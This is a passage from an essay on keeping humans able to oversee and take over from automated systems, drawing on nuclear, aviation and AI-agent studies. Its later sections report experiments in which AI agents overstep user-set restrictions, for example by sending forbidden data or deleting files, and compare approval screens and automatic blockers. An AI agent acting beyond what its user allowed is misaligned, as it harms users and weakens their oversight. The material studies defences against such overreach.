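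Reactor operators also have to pass an annual operating test and take part in continuous retraining. The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults, which operators can practise on a simulator if they don't perform them at the plant. They must practise 12 every year, including loss of coolant, the kind of accident that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. They must practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. The regulator can also approve a programme designed differently.

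This comes much closer to testing whether someone can intervene. The annual test covers a sample of the required skills, so an operator may have to recognise a fault without knowing in advance which one to expect. But as Bainbridge noted, trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

These requirements may change, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its regulations under a presidential order. Its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the part on operators' licences among those the agency plans to amend. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Neither document specifies whether the shift requirement will change, and it was still in force in August 2026.

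### What the aviation regulator could not measure

A regulator can more easily enforce a rule about practice if it knows how much practice people get. The FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

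Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, then told the auditors that its pilots rarely if ever flew there. Asking pilots how much they practise would not have supplied the missing information, because an earlier study of 30 airline pilots, cited by the auditors, suggests that pilots overestimate their manual skills.

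The auditors also found that pilots could pass proficiency checks without showing much manual skill. The checks allowed varying amounts of automation, and a pilot who conducted them for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake. The auditors describe a 2013 NASA study in which researchers gave pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in a less predictable form. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn from the scripted version may not carry over well to real flights.

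The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define measures of how well pilots monitor their aircraft, and set standards for deciding whether pilots get enough chances to practise flying by hand. The FAA partly accepted the first recommendation. It offered to define pilots' monitoring duties but declined to base training on measurements. It agreed to the second and pointed to a training rule it had already issued. The auditors considered both replies inadequate.

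Airlines have since had to comply with the training rule, which had a 2019 deadline. It requires pilots to practise hand-flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls, and flight without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the Air France 447 crew faced. In non-binding guidance in 2022, the FAA also advised airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights and to check their policies against flight data. In the same guidance, it acknowledged that many of the required hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommended adding unexpected ones.

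The FAA also advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. This is reasonable, because a pilot could meet such a quota in calm cruising flight and learn little. But airlines can record how often pilots fly by hand without setting a quota, and two of the nine airlines in the audit were already analysing the data needed to do so. Neither the training rule nor the advice requires the others to do the same, so the FAA may still not know how often airline pilots fly by hand.

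## Ways to keep people able to intervene, and when to stop relying on them

Operators lose the ability to intervene in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. If operators miss faults because a display hides them, more training in repairs will not help. Flying by hand on a clear day keeps a pilot's handling of the aircraft smooth, but it gives almost no experience of diagnosing a false airspeed reading. An airline that recorded how often its pilots fly by hand would therefore still have to decide what that practice is for.

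### Practice at work and in simulators

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it in ordinary work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Pilots who have practised recently fly more precisely, which is consistent with her advice but is only a correlation. Most shifts also contain none of the faults that a plant needs its operators to handle. During manual control, the process usually runs less efficiently than it does under automation.

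Pilots may be able to practise some mental skills without flying manually. Most of the serious errors that Casner and colleagues saw in their simulator came from pilots losing track of where the aircraft was and what came next. A pilot could practise keeping track with the autopilot on, by working out the next heading and altitude before the computer displays them. Their results suggest that this might work, but they did not test it.

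According to Bainbridge, operators need a simulator to practise for rare faults, and how realistic it has to be depends on the skill being taught. Simple pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise faults that show in steady readings, as long as they can wait for the readings to settle. If a fault shows only in how the readings change, the simulator's readings have to change as the plant's would. Learning to recognise faults does not teach operators to choose a remedy or to deal with a fault they have never met.

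Her larger objection is that "unknown faults cannot be simulated". Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave, because the fault has never happened. Trainers can still use known faults that the trainee does not expect.

Practising varied, unpredictable failures seems to help, within limits. In a Dutch simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The other ten met the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing and wind, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice. But when all 20 pilots then faced an unexpected combination of a weak engine and a failing rudder, nine of the second group landed on the runway, compared with two of the first.

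The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, and the groups did not differ significantly. The varied practice had apparently taught pilots how thrust, speed and rudder interact, rather than a general ability to cope with surprises. The tests came soon after the practice, so they don't show how long the advantage lasts.

Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An employer may therefore be able to preserve a skill even after the job that used to teach it is gone. But it has to test what people can do after the training, because hours in a simulator don't show that they learned the skill.

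### Handing work back to the operator

A complacent operator may have all the necessary skill but not be looking. One remedy is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between the machine and the person during the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. In the simulation, the engine gauges were monitored automatically.

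Parasuraman and colleagues tested the effect of briefly returning one automated task, the gauges, to people. In one group, everyone took the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, which was 11% of the experiment. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups never took them back. All the groups detected few of the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more.

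The experiment does not show why this worked. Ten minutes with the gauges may have given people a better feel for them, or may just have reminded them that the gauges mattered. If a reminder is enough, a message might work as well without the risk of handing over control. The experiment also does not show whether the effect would last through a working day, or whether ten minutes would improve a skill that had faded over years.

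Automation can also take tasks from a busy operator and return them when the workload falls. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study in which the computer began making decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. She adds that operators have to know which tasks the computer has taken, or the operator and the computer may each leave a task to the other.

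Automation also has to help with the task that has become harder. In another experiment, 60 students drove a simulated robot vehicle while looking for enemies and watching a map for changes. The map became harder to follow in busy periods. Automation that switched on only during these periods reduced workload if it signalled changes on the map, but increased workload if it took over the driving. If automation always helps when operators are busy, they also lose practice in the conditions where taking over is hardest.

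### Displays that show effort, limits and faults

An operator who has lost track of the system needs better information more than practice. In the earlier icing example, the altimeter looked normal while the autopilot was using 94% of the lift the wing could still produce. A gauge showing how hard the autopilot was working could have warned the crew, but only if it allowed for the ice. As the aircraft slowed from 200 knots to 160, a gauge that assumed a clean wing would have risen from 40% to

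40% × (200/160)² = 62.5%

The crew could have noticed that rise, but would still have thought the wing had more than a third of its lift in reserve. Because a fault can lower the limit as well as raise the effort, an alarm that sounds at an unexplained rise would be safer than one that sounds only when the gauge reaches 90%.

The moving control column in the icing experiment is some evidence that visible effort helps, but the experiment did not include a still column for comparison, so it can't show how much.

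Bainbridge argued that operators will not watch a display showing the correct range for each reading if the computer almost never fails. A computer that can calculate the range can also monitor the reading and sound an alarm. These displays are probably more useful for understanding a fault than for noticing it. She also worried that operators used to a computer's displays could lose them in an emergency, and she approved of a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to instruments and leave only the detail to software. AWS's engineers had a similar problem when the outage they were repairing disabled some of their tools.

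Her demand that machines "fail obviously" can conflict with keeping the system stable. An autopilot that stopped compensating for ice would make the problem obvious by destabilizing the aircraft. It would be better for the autopilot to keep compensating and alert the crew that it is doing so.

An AI checker can fail without visible symptoms because it keeps running while it misses errors. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker regularly on new cases with known answers. A falling score would show that the work had drifted beyond what the checker can handle, but the test would reveal only the kinds of error that someone had thought to include.

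### Remedies for people who supervise AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argued that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them, list more than 20 remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Most come from earlier research, but they propose a few themselves, such as tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They don't test any of the remedies on people supervising agents. The table lists some of the main ideas with the evidence from other work.

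| Remedy | What it should prevent | Evidence so far | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the agent's recommendation | Adopting the agent's view | Mixed, from other AI tools | Time and annoyance |
| Answer a question before approving | Approving without thinking | Mixed, from other AI tools | Time and annoyance |
| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Careless review that nobody notices | Students who had seen an aid fail checked it better | Less trust in a good agent |
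| Take breaks and rotate overseers | Fatigue | Breaks help in simple watching tasks | Newcomers lack the current picture |
| Practise regularly without AI | Fading skill | Indirect, from pilots and learners | Slower work |
| Separate the overseer from whoever benefits | Reluctance to stop the agent | Reasoning about incentives | An extra person, who knows less about the aim |

Before giving approval, an operator might have to answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" or "Which assumption does this approval rest on?" Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The techniques that worked best were often the ones people found most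 frustrating.

These devices don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. A developer who has to give a reason fifty times a day could also start pasting in the same one.

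The AutoCAMS experiment gives some support for planting errors, because students who had seen the aid fail rarely followed its later wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge, however, thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The number of planted errors probably matters. If an agent makes one real error in 1,000 actions and the company plants 20 more, about 95% of the errors a reviewer could find are planted, and the reviewer may learn to look only for the planted kind. Telling reviewers straight away that an error was a test should limit the damage to their trust.

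Mitchell and colleagues also warn that recording how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is a form of workplace surveillance. Employers could use the records to judge performance, and reviewers who knew this might wait ten seconds before clicking but read no more than before.

Rotation makes sense when attention falls during a watch, as it did in Mackworth's clock-watching experiments. But operators in the plants Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. If operators of a similar process swapped every half-hour with no overlap, the person in charge would lack that feel at least half the time. Rotation is easier to justify when people swap between separate jobs, because nobody has to take over an unfinished one.

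### What friction costs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of more careful approval. In the study, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve agents' actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice data.

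Each volunteer used one of four screens. The fourth, called a ledger, combined the relevant earlier steps into one statement of what the action would do.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
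| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger's advantage over a log with the same facts could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. People found both the ledger and the log much more demanding than the short description.

Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the ledger adds about 28 minutes of reviewing per 100 requests and prevents about 0.31 unsafe approvals. Preventing one unsafe approval therefore takes about an hour and a half of extra reviewing and leads to 19 more refusals of legitimate actions. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action would have leaked a company's customer records, but not if the user could have undone it in a minute. The benefit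 may be smaller in practice, because the volunteers made only 12 decisions each and had little time to grow tired of the screen.

Users can also turn off approval prompts or approve actions without reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some users chose automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

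Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve every action and still let through about 40% of the overreach. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked overreach about 20 percentage points less often.

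People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves caused little of the damage. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant most decisions came back to them during the day. Perhaps having written the rules reassured them.

A more promising idea is to screen actions by risk and ask the user only about the dangerous ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, described this as the only design claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, but found no product that uses it. The automatic check in Claude Code is similar, but it usually blocks a dangerous action without asking the user.

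### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An organisation that knows all of this may still let its reviewers' skill decline, and for a sensible reason. Gan and Gan show how with a mathematical model in which people and an automatic checker look for the same kind of error. The model uses the sensitivity d′ from signal detection theory:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 represents what people can detect without special training, K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the checker's evidence, which falls to zero when the checker fails. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′ − 1.645.

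The organisation pays for practice and training and bears the full harm from every missed error. It foresees that skills will fade and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. The table compares two checkers after a long period without a failure.

| | Weaker checker (G = 2.25) | Better checker (G = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the organisation keeps (K) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
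| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected after ten periods without it | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the better checker keeps less skill because skill adds little while that checker works. Starting from a K of 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection from about 53% to 64% with the weaker checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the better one. If the better checker failed, the same unit would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%. But the checker works 80% of the time in the model, so the organisation gives this benefit less weight.

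The better checker is still worth having on average, because it leaves 8.8% of errors undetected over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the weaker one. The 8.8% combines a miss rate of about 0.7% during the 80% of the time when the checker works with 41.3% during the rest. An organisation that needs protection when the checker fails has to make that a separate requirement. Requiring the organisation with the better checker to always be able to detect at least half of the errors would raise its costs by about 15%. The same requirement would add no cost with the weaker checker.

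These numbers come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan call "illustrative, not estimated". They assume, for instance, that 15% of skill is lost each period, that failures tend to last, and that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a bad update both disabled the checker and introduced errors, an organisation that had planned for equal error rates would have kept too little skill even to minimise its own costs.

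The result also holds only if skill and the checker are substitutes. If a checker produces evidence that only an expert can interpret, improving it could make expertise more valuable. There are examples of weaker unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but none shows that an organisation cut back on skill because its checker had improved.

During a failure, the organisation could also accept more false alarms. In the model, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises initial detection by the better checker's staff from 21.5% to 50.6%, but reviewers also hold up four times as much sound work.

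### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training that starts when the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. In an example from Gan and Gan, an organisation always needs a skill of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and waits four periods for new training to take effect. Its existing skill must therefore cover the decision at the start and those after one, two and three periods.

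If it starts with S, it has 0.9S after one period, 0.81S after two and 0.729S after three. The last amount must still be at least 1:

0.9³ × S ≥ 1, so S ≥ 1/0.729 ≈ 1.37

An organisation that starts with exactly 1 falls short after the first period. The reserve it needs grows quickly as training takes longer. If training took eight periods, it would have to cover seven losses, so it would need to start with 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

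Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If training adds 0.1 in every period, starting with 1 is enough, because the gain offsets the 0.1 the organisation loses. Checking by hand during the failure might also slow the loss.

To use this calculation, an organisation has to test reviewers without the checker on many cases, both faulty and sound. Even with 100 of each, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 for one of the model's organisations, while its skill would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice or training. Testing the same people over longer intervals, or combining results from several people, would make the loss easier to detect.

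### When to stop relying on a person

Gan and Gan point out that a system may need little or no human reserve if something else provides protection in time. Designers have at least three alternatives to a human fallback, each suited to different conditions.

| Arrangement | Where it is the better choice |
|---|---|
| Human fallback | Failures are varied and leave time to think, and the person has independent evidence and regular practice |
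| Automatic safe shutdown | Engineers can define the danger, stopping is safe, and false stops are cheap |
| Independent automatic check | A second system can detect the error without sharing the first one's weaknesses |
| No deployment | Nothing else works in time and the harm would be unacceptable |

Where both a person and an automatic shutdown could respond, the shutdown is better if

n × (s − h) × L > f × c

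where n is the number of real failures a year, s and h are the chances that the shutdown and the person succeed, L is the loss from an unhandled failure, f is the number of false stops a year and c is the cost of each. Suppose a plant has one dangerous failure every ten years, which would cost $50 million. The shutdown works 99% of the time and the operator 70%. The shutdown then saves $1.45 million a year on average. If each false stop costs $100,000, the plant can tolerate 14 a year before the operator becomes the cheaper choice. A saving on training would favour the shutdown further.

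Automatic checks can do some of this work for AI agents. Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their ledger without a reviewer, and it detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. When the software could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Volunteers who used the ledger still approved 24.2% of unsafe actions, though the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. The software needs a reliable record of the agent's actions and a clear statement of what the user forbids.

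A second check adds less if it shares a weakness with the first. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%. If a shared cause, such as the same incorrect reference data, makes both miss the same 2% of errors, they together miss about 2.7%. A human reviewer who reads the same data can miss the same errors. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands also showed that a person is not automatically a good second check.

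Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, described by Penn Medicine, tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. But a review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

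Those delays were an exception. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. But the delays still show why a hospital may want someone who can quickly overrule the machine. For some patients, prescribing a drug and blocking the prescription both carry serious risks, and a simple rule about two drugs cannot account for both risks.

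### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-air. Bainbridge used it as an example of a system that either the operator or the machine must stabilise, and left open which should do it. The two can also share the work, with the machine keeping the aircraft steady so that the crew have time to find out what is wrong.

If a computer had held a suitable nose angle and thrust during the minute of false airspeed readings on Air France 447, the pilots could have had a steady aircraft and working instruments. They would still have had to recognise the problem, but without also having to fly by hand at high altitude for the first time.

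The same approach proved dangerous on the 737 MAX, where software meant to help the pilots pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, and they had to counteract it. An automatic response has to rely on data that the original fault has not corrupted. More sensors of the same kind may not be enough, because ice can block several airspeed probes at once. Gyroscopes that measure the nose angle do not depend on those probes.

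Even a reliable stabiliser only gains time, because the crew or a computer must still land the aircraft before it runs out of fuel. If an airline cannot rely on either to handle a likely failure, it has to act before take-off, while it can still ground the aircraft.
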